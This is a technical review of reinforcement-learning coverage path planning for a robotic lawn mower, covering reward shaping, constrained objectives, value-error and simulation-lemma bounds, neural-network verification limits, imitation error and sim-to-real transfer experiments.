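In the usual formulation, a task with a definite end needs no discount. Heydari, Saha and Ganapathy (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Coverage Path Planning with Implicit Cellular Decomposition*, derived a coverage reward with a discount factor of 1 from a statement of the problem. They then trained with 0.99, because discounting makes the training signal less noisy. Knox and colleagues describe the same difference between the stated problem and the training setup in research on driving, where nearly all papers discount to help the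 learning algorithm. With the added discount, the robot learns to solve a slightly different problem from the one its designers wrote down.

Heydari and colleagues also changed the problem by setting a 90% coverage goal. Like the mower's 99% limit, this goal gives the robot no incentive to cover the rest of the area.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Designers often add rewards that are not part of the goal but are meant to help the robot learn, a practice known as reward shaping. These rewards can teach unwanted behaviour. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle, with a bonus for progress towards its destination, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus on part of every lap.

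Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one form of shaping avoids this. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number for each state that says roughly how promising it is. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out why this works. In the discounted sum, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once, a step later, with a minus sign, and the two cancel. After T steps only γᵀ × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state) remains. The first part shrinks to zero as T grows, as long as the potential is bounded, and the second is the same for every policy. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's total by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. For tasks that end, a standard extra condition is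 that the potential be zero in every final state. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other form of shaping based on single moves is safe in every environment.

The mower's variation term is almost of this form. With V as the length of the edge in metres and Φ = −V/0.26, the term equals Φ(s′) − Φ(s). It lacks the factor of 0.99 on the new potential, and so splits into two parts:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.99 × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − 0.01 × V(s′)/0.26.

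The part in brackets is potential-based shaping. The rest is a penalty at every step for the current length of the edge. The penalty is 0.1 points per step for a 2.6-metre edge, the same as the time penalty, and nearly eight times that for a 20-metre edge.

This penalty can change which policy is best. If two plans mow the same amount of grass at every moment, but one has 2.6 metres more edge for 50 seconds, proper shaping would score them equally. Under the actual reward, the plan with the longer edge loses about 6 points, so the other plan would have the higher expected reward even with a 50% risk of a collision. The term also fails the condition on final states, because a finished lawn still has an edge around it.

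Multiplying the new variation by 0.99 and setting the potential to zero when the run ends would repair the shaping, but it might bring the thin strips back. If the mower leaves strips only because it has not yet learned the best policy, proper shaping could help it learn. But if leaving strips is the best policy under a discounted area reward, proper shaping cannot change that, and the mower may cut the strips only because of the edge penalty. Jonnarth and colleagues describe the strips as slowing convergence towards the best path, which suggests the first explanation, but they did not test a version with the discount.

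Other coverage work has adopted the same formula. *RL-Based Coverage Path Planning for Deformable Objects on 3D Surfaces* (2026) applies it to a flattened map of a curved surface, again as a plain difference. Heydari and colleagues also reward differences in estimated coverage. Their reward is exactly potential-based with the discount factor of 1 they derived, but not with the 0.99 they used in training.

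In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), a model that interprets images supplies the shaping potential, and the best policy stays the same even if the model is wrong. A poor potential can still slow learning, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. On a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based terms sped up learning only slightly but were much less sensitive to their weights than ordinary shaping. This lower sensitivity would be useful for a mower whose variation weight can make standing still optimal.

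Even with perfect shaping, the theorem compares policies only by their total reward. It does not establish how close a trained network comes to the best policy, or whether that policy avoids collisions.

### Limits instead of prices

A constrained Markov decision process keeps collisions out of the reward. The designer defines a separate cost, such as 1 per collision, and looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost is at most a limit d. This lets the designer choose a tolerable number of collisions instead of guessing how large the penalty for each one should be. A common training method still penalizes collisions, but it adjusts the penalty automatically, raising it while the average cost is above the limit and lowering it otherwise.

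Coverage itself can be the constraint. Heydari and colleagues began with the problem

minimise the expected time, subject to P(C > η) ≥ α,

where C is the fraction covered when the robot stops, η is the required fraction and α is the required probability. They then replaced the constraint with a charge per step, because for every α some charge gives the same solution. In the experiments, however, they set the charge for revisiting a cell to 0.5 without working out which α that corresponds to. In three simulated rooms with a coverage goal of 90%, the learned policy covered 86.3%, 89.5% and 85.3% on average. A hybrid that mowed in a fixed zigzag and used learning only to choose where to go next reached the goal in all three.

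A limit on expected cost is also weaker than a limit on every run. If the mower may have 0.1 collisions per lawn on average, it can have one collision on every tenth lawn, or ten on every hundredth. The limit does bound the probability of failure, because the average would exceed 0.1 if more than 10% of runs included a collision. This bound holds only for the distribution of lawns in the constraint. It no longer holds if the cost is discounted like the reward, because a collision ten minutes into the run then counts as only six millionths of a collision.

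Setting d to zero would rule out collisions, apart from events of probability zero. But training estimates the expected cost from simulated runs, and no finite number of runs can show that this cost is exactly zero. Ruling out an action altogether requires a rule that applies while the robot is moving, such as the mask in Sepúlveda and Ruz's maritime planner. Without the mask, the vessel could reduce its movement costs by returning to base early.

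### Why designers reward every step

A much simpler reward would give 1 point for a run that covers everything without a collision and 0 for any other run. It would have no weights to tune, and a policy that always earned the point would do exactly what the owner wants.

An untrained mower would almost never earn a reward given only for covering the whole lawn. A run would score 0 whether it covered 80% of the lawn or went nowhere, so training would have no basis for favoring the better run. Bahrpeyma names sparse and delayed rewards as a central obstacle to efficient reinforcement learning, and Heydari and colleagues abandoned the idea of rewarding coverage only at the end because learning would have been slow. A large final bonus can help on short tasks. Sepúlveda and Ruz give 100 points for completing a tour of fewer than 50 moves, but a mower needs thousands of steps.

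This is a good defence of training a robot with dense rewards. It also means that a high total reward is poor evidence that the robot does what its owner wants. Knox and colleagues therefore recommend defining the true objective separately from any shaping, and reporting how the trained policy scores on both. Jonnarth and colleagues do something similar by measuring coverage times and collisions directly instead of relying on total reward.

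## Why error bounds for a learned policy are vacuous or out of reach

Measured coverage times and collision counts show how a policy performed in the gardens where it was tested, but a proof has to cover every garden in the stated class. Some obstacles to such a proof are fundamental and would remain even with unlimited computing power. Others come from the amount of computation required, which better tools or smaller networks could reduce.

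### No path to deviate from

An end-to-end policy plans no path, so it has no tracking error to bound. This is a matter of principle, but a mild one, because nobody wants a small tracking error for its own sake. The owner wants cut grass and unbroken flowerpots, and a guarantee can refer to those directly:

for every garden in a stated class and every disturbance in a stated set, the robot covers 99% of the reachable ground by time T and never touches an obstacle.

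Simulating the policy without disturbances does not provide a useful reference path. The simulation cannot be run for an unmapped garden, and even with a map, distance from the simulated path would be a poor measure of how well the mower does its job. If a small slip makes the mower pass a tree on the left instead of the right, it may mow the rest of the garden in a different order. It could then be ten metres from its reference path while still mowing the garden perfectly.

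The proof also becomes much larger when the robot has no planned path to track. A tracking error bound holds on every lawn because the equation for the error leaves out the robot's position on the lawn. A policy's actions depend on its maps, so any equation for its behaviour has to include the fences, the shed and every strip the robot has already cut. A mower's tracking error has five variables, while the coverage map alone has 40,000 cells, each covered or uncovered, at the finest resolution on the largest of the random training lawns, 7.5 metres square.

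### Bounds from the value estimate

Reinforcement learning does have error bounds of its own, which limit how much reward a policy can lose. The value of a state is the discounted reward that the best possible policy would collect from there on. Suppose a program has an estimate of this value that is wrong by at most e in every state, and the robot always takes the action that looks best according to the estimate. This is called a greedy policy. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that from any state it collects at most

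2γe / (1 − γ)

less than the best policy, where γ is the discount factor. The proof looks at the state where the greedy policy loses most, and calls that loss L.

1. In this state the greedy policy chooses an action b, although another action a is best. It does so because b looks at least as good.
2. The estimate can make the state after b look better than it is by at most e, and the state after a look worse by at most e. Both states are one step away, so the mistake itself loses at most 2γe.
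3. From the next state on, the policy loses at most L again, which one step of discounting reduces to γL.

Together these give L ≤ 2γe + γL, and solving for L gives the bound.

With the mower's discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 198e. The area reward is at most 1 per step, so its discounted sum is at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A mower that never moves loses at most this much, so a bound of 100 or more is vacuous because it does not rule out such a mower. The bound reaches 100 when e is about 0.5, which is the reward for mowing 6.5 cm of fresh lane. To guarantee that the policy loses less than the penalty for one collision, the estimate would have to be within 0.05 points of the true value in every state.

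The result assumes that the program obtains its value estimate somehow and then stops. Soft actor-critic, the mower's training method, works more like approximate policy iteration, which alternates between estimating the current policy's value and improving the policy. Errors in the estimates build up over the rounds. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer and Lesner, 2012) gives the standard bound for the eventual loss when each estimate is wrong by up to e. The bound is 2γe/(1 − γ)², or 19,800e for the mower, and it is vacuous once e passes 0.005, the reward for mowing less than a millimetre.

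The table shows both bounds for three discount factors. The bracketed numbers are the values of e at which each bound equals the largest possible area reward.

| Discount factor | Time for a reward to shrink to about 37% | Largest discounted area reward | Bound for one value estimate | Bound for policy iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 seconds | 10 | 18e (0.56) | 180e (0.056) |
| 0.99 | 50 seconds | 100 | 198e (0.51) | 19,800e (0.005) |
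| 0.999 | 8 minutes | 1,000 | 1,998e (0.50) | 1,998,000e (0.0005) |

A lower discount factor makes the numbers look better, but it also makes the robot short-sighted. It hardly changes the tolerable error for a single value estimate because, as Singh and Yee explain, the bound amounts to losing about 2e at every step, where e is the error in that estimate. When a step can earn at most 1 point, an error of half a point is enough for the bound to allow the robot to lose everything.

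The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023) call the bound for a single estimate quite likely loose, and the true loss on any particular lawn may well be far smaller. But Scherrer and Lesner use a simple example to show that the constant for policy iteration cannot be improved in general. In their example, the states form a row. From each state the robot can step towards the start of the row without penalty, or stay where it is and incur one. For states far along the row, the penalty approaches 198e per step at the mower's discount factor. The best policy never incurs a penalty. Yet errors of size e in just two states per round can make staying look exactly as good as stepping, in one state further along the row each round. If the policy then stays in such a far state for ever, it loses nearly 198e at every step, for a discounted total of nearly 19,800e.

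They also found that the bound falls to 198e if the robot keeps all the policies from its training and cycles through them, one per step. Cycling through only the last hundred gives about 312e. For the second option, the mower would have to store a hundred networks and switch between them every half second, and e would still have to be below about 0.3 everywhere.

### Small on average, unknown at worst

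All these bounds depend on the largest error over all states, whereas training reduces the critic's average error on batches of stored steps. Suppose the critic is exactly right except in one state out of 5,000, where it is off by 50 points. Its average error is only 0.01 points, but its largest error is 50, so the bound is 9,900 points. Rare errors may also have a disproportionate effect, because the policy favors actions with high estimates and so tends to visit states that the critic overrates.

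In theory, reinforcement learning finds the best policy if it interacts with its environment forever, but real training has to stop, so it covers only the most probable situations. Ghaffari (2024) describes this underlying problem in *Testing and Symbolic Analysis For Reinforcement Learning* and proposes analysing the simulator's code to find starting states that lead to different outcomes, then beginning some training runs there. This gave faster learning and higher rewards. It makes large errors in rare states less likely, but it doesn't limit how large those errors can be.

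No one can measure e directly either, because that would require knowing the value of the best policy. Singh and Yee describe a substitute, which compares the estimate for each state with the value implied by the rewards and estimates one step ahead. If the largest discrepancy is δ, then e is at most δ/(1 − γ). This removes the need to know the best policy's value but adds another factor of 100, so the bound becomes 19,800δ. Like e, δ is a maximum over every state, including every garden and every pattern of cut grass.

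No finite sample of states can establish the maximum error δ unless we know something about how the error varies between the sampled states. Analysing the network itself could in theory prove a bound on δ, but the obstacle is the amount of computation required.

Even a good bound on lost reward may guarantee little about coverage. Singh and Yee warn that when the task is to reach a goal, discounting can leave very little difference in value between reaching it and never reaching it. For the ten-point patch on the far side of a 75-metre garden, the difference is 0.03 points. Ruling out a policy that never goes there would require 198e to be less than 0.03, so the estimate would have to be accurate to within 0.00015 points everywhere.

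### A policy can drive in circles for ever

Unlike a classical planner, a learned policy has no rule that forces the number of uncovered cells to fall.

Suppose nothing in the garden moves, the robot knows its exact position, and the policy is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action for the same observation. The robot is beside the shed, facing north. A minute later it is back in the same place, with the same heading and speed, and has cut no new grass and found no new obstacles in between. Its maps and lidar readings are the same as before, so it takes the same action and reaches the same next position, and the same is true of every step after that. The robot will repeat this loop, which can be as short as standing still, until its battery runs out.

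A deterministic policy can therefore be complete only if it never returns to the same state with unchanged maps while grass remains. A network might break this condition when two uncut patches of about equal value lie on opposite sides of the lawn. The robot sets off towards the left patch, but halfway there a slight error in the network makes the right one look better, so it turns round. On the other side the opposite happens, and the robot turns back towards the left. C\* avoids this by driving all the way to the retreat node it has chosen, whereas the policy makes a new choice every half second.

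On a grid, the argument means that a long enough simulation can settle whether a deterministic policy is complete for one known garden. A lawn of 5,600 cells, with four headings, has 22,400 possible poses. If the policy makes that many moves without changing its maps, it must have repeated a pose and will never finish. With continuous positions, the robot may circle for ever without returning to exactly the same point, so a simulation may never find a repeat. In either case, proving completeness over a whole class of gardens requires an argument about the network that covers all of them.

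If the robot keeps drawing its speeds at random in use, as it did in training, it will eventually do something different and leave the loop. Suppose that from every state it has a probability of at least p of covering a new cell within the next K steps. Then it needs at most K/p steps on average to cover each new cell, and it eventually finishes with probability 1.

It is hard to find a useful p. A patch 5 metres away is about 40 steps off at top speed. If we can prove only that each of those steps goes the right way with probability at least one half, then p is 1 in 2⁴⁰. At 20 seconds per attempt, the bound on the average time to reach that patch is about 700,000 years. The real time may be a minute, but we can't show that with this proof. Completeness also requires a time by which the robot is certain to have finished, and there is still no such time.

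The random actions also create a safety problem. They get the robot out of every loop because every speed and turn has some chance of occurring, including those that would drive it into a nearby wall. A policy that escapes every loop this way cannot guarantee that it never hits anything unless something outside the policy blocks such actions.

Neither the network's design nor its training provides a progress measure. A particular network may still happen to make progress in every garden, but proving that it does would require verifying its behaviour over a whole run.

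### Thousands of decisions in a row

Verifying a network means proving a statement about its outputs for every input in a set. The mower's network uses about 17,500 ReLU neurons, which pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. Each neuron is therefore in one of two modes, and once all the modes are fixed, the network is a linear function. The number of conceivable combinations of modes has more than 5,000 digits. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, note that network verification is NP-complete, a result that Katz and colleagues proved for ReLU networks in 2017. No known method is therefore fast on every network. The obstacle is computing time, and it does not make any particular network impossible to verify.

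The mower's network, with 800,000 parameters and 12,312 inputs, is not unusually large for verifying a single decision. An annual competition tests verification tools on problems of that size and larger. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists a benchmark with a network of 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs, though the tools did not necessarily solve every problem. A typical question is whether a network still recognises a picture after a tiny change to its pixels. The equivalent for the mower might be whether it still turns away from a particular wall when every lidar distance is off by up to a centimetre.

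Neural network verification is an active field. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. Eleven took part in 2026, when second place went to a tool that two people at Stony Brook University had built in two months using an AI coding agent.

Completeness and collision avoidance are statements about a whole run, however, in which each decision changes what the network receives next. To verify such a closed loop, a tool usually works as follows:

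1. It starts with a set of possible states, such as a small box of positions and headings.
2. It computes a set that contains every action the network could take in those states.
3. It computes a set that contains every state the robot could then reach in one step, under any allowed disturbance.
4. It repeats the last two steps from the new set.

If none of these sets touches an obstacle, the robot is safe for that stretch of time. But the exact sets have complicated shapes, so the tool encloses them in simpler, slightly larger ones. The extra room counts as possible states in the next step, where the tool enlarges the set again. If the set grows by 1% per step, an uncertainty of 1 mm becomes 14 cm after 500 steps and 21 metres after 1,000 steps, or a little over eight minutes for the mower. By then the set covers the whole garden and the proof has failed, even if the real robot never strays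 by more than a few millimetres.

Sasaki and colleagues saw this happen in the 2026 edition of a second competition, for closed-loop systems. In one benchmark, a network trained by reinforcement learning controls a small spacecraft as it docks with another. The simulated runs looked stable over 40 seconds, but the set one tool computed "explodes over time". Another tool could prove safety only after halving the range of starting speeds. No tool solved the full problem, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its unusual nonlinear safety condition.

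The table compares the mower with the benchmarks in that competition. The navigation benchmark is most like the mower's task. In it, a robot has to drive around one square obstacle, whose position is known, and reach a goal in six seconds.

| | Navigation benchmark | Largest in any 2026 benchmark | Learned mower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 128 | 1,000 at most | about 17,500 |
| Network inputs | 4 | 12 | 12,312 |
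| Decisions in a run | 30 | 500 | 3,800 to 17,900 |

The figures for the mower's runs are its times to reach 99% coverage on the six test lawns. The benchmark with 500 decisions is a pole balancing on a cart, and most of the tools failed on it. The one that succeeded did so only after the range of starting states was cut to 40% in each direction. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that frequent decisions are part of the difficulty because each one adds excess to the set.

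Progress on these problems is slower than the growth of the single-decision competition might suggest. The 2026 edition reused all twelve benchmarks from 2025, and the returning tools could prove essentially the same things as before, although one had become much faster. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) put the limit for closed-loop proofs at a few hundred neurons, while the motion planners they want to make safe often have millions of parameters.

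Verification tools usually keep the sets tight by splitting the starting set into pieces and verifying each one separately. One tool used 640 pieces for the navigation benchmark. Splitting works well when there are few variables. Halving the range of each of a tracker's five error variables gives 32 pieces, but halving the range of each of the mower's 12,312 inputs would give a number of pieces with more than 3,700 digits.

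That comparison is a little unfair, because the inputs do not vary independently. They follow from the garden, the robot's position and heading, and what it has covered so far. A tool could instead split the position and heading, which are only three numbers, but it would then also have to model how the lidar scans the garden and how the software draws, rotates and shrinks the maps. A millimetre of movement can flip a map cell from uncovered to covered, and with thousands of cells the number of possible maps grows quickly.

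Even a completed proof would leave a small gap, because many verification tools model calculations with exact numbers, whereas a computer rounds them. Ladner and colleagues describe how earlier competitions allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that broke a condition slightly. In principle, one tool could therefore prove a statement, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample has had to meet the original conditions exactly to count as a full refutation. Rounding matters only in borderline cases, such as a mower passing a wall with no clearance.

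### What counts as a garden

Every guarantee covers all gardens in some class, and that class has to be defined. A few numbers, such as the largest slip, are enough to define it for a tracker, but defining it is much harder for a policy that reacts to everything it sees.

The program that generates the mower's random training maps is one possible definition of the environments a proof must cover. It is precise and not very complicated. An open 7.5-metre lawn has at most 14 round obstacles, so 28 coordinates describe them all. But a proof for those lawns would not apply to a garden with a hedge, a hose on the grass or a glass door that the lidar beam passes through. One could add these to the definition, but nobody would know when the list was complete.

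A proof about a classical planner also needs a definition of the environments it covers, but for C\* a few general conditions are enough. It makes no difference whether an obstacle is a hedge or a hose, provided the sensors register it, because the proof follows the planner's rule, which treats all obstacles alike. A network may respond differently to a round pond and a square one, even though nobody designed it to. The definition therefore has to describe everything that might affect the network, and the proof has to account for all of it.

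The problem is worse with cameras, because no formula describes all the pictures a garden can produce. Some benchmarks in the 2026 verification competition use a generative network in place of the camera. In one, the network takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. The verification tool then has to prove that a second network reads the right distance from the picture. In another, the controller of a taxiing aircraft receives pictures generated from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers describing the surroundings. Joining the two networks means the tool has to check a range of values for only four or five numbers, instead of all possible pictures, which would be impossible.

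Such a proof covers only the pictures that the generative network can produce. Experiments are needed to test whether these include what a real camera will see, for example on a wet morning in October. This obstacle is one of principle, because no computation can show that the class of gardens checked includes the real garden where the robot will work, even if a faster computer can check a larger class.

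### Copying a planner does not copy its proof

Small differences between C\* and a network trained to imitate it can add up, even if the network does what the planner does almost all of the time. Imitation is appealing because C\* has a completeness proof and the network could be fast and smooth.

In 2010 Ross and Bagnell analysed a network that learns from recordings of an expert. If the network makes a mistake on a fraction ε of the steps along the expert's own paths, and each bad step adds a loss of at most 1, the extra loss over T steps can be as high as ε × T². This is because a single mistake can take the robot somewhere the expert never went, where the recordings don't help, and it may then get every remaining step wrong. For a run of 5,000 steps with one mistake in 10,000, the bound is 2,500, or half the steps in the run. With one mistake in 5,000, the bound is vacuous because it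 rises to 5,000, the loss from getting every step wrong.

The error can be much worse for continuous actions such as speeds. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that it can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in systems that look harmless and when both the expert and the copy are simple policies. A network that picks from a list of moves can copy most of them exactly, but a network that outputs a speed is nearly always slightly off, and each deviation can contribute to the next.

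The same paper proves that plain imitation avoids the build-up if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of possible situations, and gives evidence that more sophisticated policies can reduce it. But if the system itself is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in error in general.

These results concern imitation, so they don't apply directly to Jonnarth and colleagues' mower. It learned by driving in a simulator, where it experienced the consequences of its own mistakes and could learn to correct them. Its maps also help, because any strip it misses stays on the frontier map. But the results do show that a network that nearly always agrees with a proven planner isn't necessarily nearly as reliable.

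### Small and structured policies

Some learned policies can still be verified. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and a designer can choose an easier one. In the closed-loop competition, three tools proved that a network with 500 neurons steers a simple car into a small target area within ten seconds, for every starting state in a small box and every disturbance within a very small limit. Each tool completed the proof in about ten seconds or less.

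Training can also make a policy easier to verify. The navigation benchmark has two networks of the same size, one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and the other trained on whole sets of states at a time, so that small changes in its input had less effect. One tool took 412 seconds to verify the first network and 2.3 seconds to verify the second, and two other tools could verify only the second.

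Successful proofs of this kind involve few inputs, a short run and a fixed task. Nath and colleagues, for example, leave the large planner unverified and prove that a small tracking network of at most 100 neurons follows particular paths safely. The mower's policy differs most in its maps, which supply 12,288 of its 12,312 inputs and are its only record of where it still has to go. Before today's closed-loop tools could handle a coverage policy, a designer would have to move the maps out of the network and into another component, such as a planner with its own proof.

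## What happens when the world differs from training

Tests and proofs describe a particular robot in a particular class of gardens, but the mower someone buys will also meet wet grass, worn wheels and a neighbour's dog. A difference between the situations a policy trained on and those it meets in use is known as distribution shift. Four kinds matter for a coverage robot:

- Layout: the garden's shape or obstacles are unlike those in training. The robot still moves in the same way, but it sees maps unlike any it has seen before.
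- Dynamics: the same command moves the robot differently, because of slip, inertia or delay.
- Sensing: the robot's readings are wrong in a new way, for instance because the satellite position drifts.
- Moving obstacles: the garden changes during the run, so the robot's map goes out of date.

A policy can cope with one kind of shift from its training conditions and fail on another, so calling it "robust" means little without specifying the kind and size of the shift. Statistical bounds that allow for shift also need a limit on its size. *The Emergence of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Path Planning* (2025), a survey, reports that most of the methods it reviews rely on tests in simulation, and that simulation benchmarks normally leave out sensor noise and delays.

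### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, bounds how much a policy's value can change when the dynamics change. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives both the usual bound and the tightest possible one.

Let p be the largest share of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong next state, over all states. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1 and is the same in the simulator and the real world.

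1. Start a simulated run and a real run in the same state, with the same policy. We can pair up their random events so that, while the runs agree, the chance that they separate at the next step is at most p.
2. After t steps, the runs still agree with probability at least (1 − p)ᵗ.
3. Runs that agree earn the same reward, and runs that have separated differ by at most 1 per step. The expected rewards at step t therefore differ by at most 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ.
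4. Discounting these differences and adding them up gives the tight bound, 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

Since 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ never exceeds p × t, the total is also at most γp/(1 − γ)², the usual bound. At the mower's discount factor of 0.99, this bound equals 9,900p, while the largest possible value is 100.

| Model error p per step | Usual bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 990 | 90.8 |
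| 1% | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The usual bound is therefore vacuous once the model error passes about 1%. To guarantee a loss of less than 10 points (the mower's penalty for one collision), the simulator must be right on about 999 steps in every 1,000. Both bounds compare the same policy in simulation and in the real garden. They double when used to limit how far the best policy in simulation falls short of the best policy in the real garden. They also grow in proportion to the range of rewards, which is more than ten times as wide once it includes the collision penalty.

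The tight bound describes a loss that can happen. Suppose the real lawn has holes that the simulator lacks, and the mower has a 1% chance of getting permanently stuck at every step. It gets stuck after 50 seconds on average, and it loses half of its discounted reward.

Most model errors are much milder than a hole, but p measures only how often the next state differs, not by how much. Suppose the simulator adds random scatter to each step with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the real robot falls short by an average of a quarter of a millimetre. This error is 0.2% of a full-speed step, but it makes p about 1%. In a simulator without randomness, the slightest constant slip makes p equal to 1. Other bounds use the distance between next states, but they apply only if the value changes gradually with position, and beside a wall a millimetre can decide whether the mower loses 10 points.

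Some versions of the lemma use an average error instead of the largest. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) averages over the states and actions that the policy visits in the simulator. At a discount factor of 0.99, its bound is 19,800 times the average error, so an average error of about 0.5% makes the bound vacuous. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) averages over real runs, and suggests that tightening the analysis would gain little, so further progress must come from training better simulators.

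### Noise that the policy trained with

Jonnarth and colleagues trained a simulated mower to cover lawns under three levels of Gaussian noise. The table gives the standard deviations and the total coverage times over the six test lawns.

| Position | Heading | Lidar | T90 | T99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 3° | 5 cm | 310 min | 409 min |
| 2 cm | 6° | 10 cm | 338 min | 486 min |
| 5 cm | 11° | 20 cm | 317 min | 434 min |

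T99 was 19% longer at the middle noise level than at the lowest, but only 6% longer at the highest. More noise should not make the task easier, so chance differences between training runs may affect T99 as much as the noise does.

Each policy was trained and tested at the same noise level. The results therefore show that a policy can learn to cope with noise its designers expected, but not how a policy trained with 1 cm of position noise would do with 5 cm. Gaussian noise also tends to average out over many readings. A satellite positioning error that stays at 5 cm to the left for ten minutes does not average out, and it would shift every lane on the coverage map in the same direction.

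### A real mower among simulated obstacles

In their later work, Jonnarth and colleagues put the policy on a real robotic mower in a 12 by 12 metre indoor arena. Motion-capture cameras supplied its position, software simulated the lidar and the obstacles, and a projector drew the scene on the floor. The motors, inertia and delays were real, so the experiment tested little besides a shift in dynamics.

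The experiment compared two policies. The "first-order" policy receives only the current observation and was trained in a simulator without inertia or delay. The "higher-order" policy also receives its last ten actions, and its simulator included the real robot's acceleration limits and delay. The times are averages over six maps that neither policy was trained on.

| Policy | World | Time per decision | T90 | T99 |
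|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | Simulation | 500 ms | 6.0 min | 9.1 min |
| First-order | Real robot | 500 ms | 7.0 min | 10.6 min |
| First-order | Real robot | 15 ms | 5.4 min | 8.3 min |
| First-order, fine-tuned | Real robot | 15 ms | 6.3 min | 10.9 min |
| Higher-order | Simulation | 500 ms | 5.8 min | 8.5 min |
| Higher-order | Real robot | 500 ms | 7.3 min | 10.3 min |
| Higher-order, fine-tuned | Real robot | 500 ms | 6.7 min | 10.2 min |

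At 500 milliseconds per decision, T99 was 16% longer on the real robot than in simulation for the first-order policy and 21% longer for the higher-order one. The more realistic simulator produced a better policy but did not narrow this gap.

Shortening the time between decisions from 500 to 15 milliseconds helped more. At top speed, the mower travels 13 cm in the longer interval but only 4 mm in the shorter one, so it can correct an error almost as soon as it occurs. The real robot then took less time than it had in simulation. However, the simulated policy decided only twice a second, so the comparison doesn't show that reality is easier than the simulator.

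Further training on the real robot (fine-tuning) made the first-order policy 31% slower. Jonnarth and colleagues suggest that the observation lacks information the policy needs. Because the robot's turning speed and acceleration are limited, it takes about a second to go from a full left turn to a full right turn. The maps and lidar readings barely change during that second, but the best action does. A policy that sees its past actions can tell which way the robot is still turning.

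For the higher-order policy, eight hours of fine-tuning cut the average T99 by only 0.1 minutes. T99 improved on two maps, stayed the same on one and got worse on three. The two maps where it improved were the ones Jonnarth and colleagues used to track progress during fine-tuning. If they used those results to decide when to stop, part of the gain may be due to that choice.

Performance also fell early in fine-tuning before it recovered. The robot moved more slowly, which Jonnarth and colleagues attributed to factors such as extra collisions and many small turns. The owner of a mower that kept learning in the garden would have to put up with a similar temporary drop. Fine-tuning also changes the network, so any proof or test of the old network would need repeating for the new one.

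On average the robot collided once every 6.2 minutes, or every 65 metres, which is more than once per map. As in simulation, most contacts were from the side. The rate is lower than the simulated mower's, but the maps were different, so the two rates are hard to compare.

The experiment did not include a real lidar, the robot's own estimate of its position, or outdoor ground with slopes and wet grass. Jonnarth and colleagues tested moving obstacles only briefly. The robot planned around the obstacles it detected and used the space again once they had gone. The researchers expect their conclusions to extend to real sensors and noisier positions because the policy coped with noise in simulation. But the policy had trained with the same noise, so this is weak evidence about sensor errors that nobody anticipated.

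### Training in many simulated worlds

Domain randomization trains a policy in many versions of the simulator. At the start of each run, the program draws new values for quantities such as slip, delay and sensor error. Researchers hope the real world will resemble another of these versions.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, prove that domain randomization works under certain conditions. They assume that training finds the policy with the highest average reward over all the simulators, and measure how much reward it loses compared with the best policy for the real world. If there are finitely many simulators, this loss grows more slowly than the length of the run, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero. The policy can use its first steps to infer which simulator it seems to be in, then act accordingly.

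The theorem has three important conditions:

1. One of the simulators matches the real dynamics.
2. The policy remembers what has happened during the run.
3. From any state, the robot can reach any other state within a limited expected time.

Without the third condition, the loss can grow in proportion to the length of the run, the worst possible rate. A mower that tests its grip beside a pond may slide in before it can use what it learns. Coverage breaks this condition even on a dry lawn, because the state includes the coverage map and the mower cannot restore grass it has cut. The first-order policy also fails the second condition, because its maps record where the mower has been but not how much its wheels slipped.

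Even where the conditions hold, the bound may be too large to help. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) gives a tighter bound on the loss, of the order of M³ × log(MH) for M clearly different simulators and H steps. Ignoring the unknown constant, this is about 10,800 for ten simulators and 5,000 steps, which is more than the maximum of 5,000 that a run can earn.

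Fickinger and colleagues also study how to choose the range of simulators by fitting the distribution of slip, friction and similar quantities to recorded data from the real robot. They prove that the fitted distribution converges to the true values as the amount of data grows, provided that the true values are among the candidates and the candidates can be told apart using the data. Recordings of a mower driving straight on dry grass, for example, contain little information about how it turns on wet grass.

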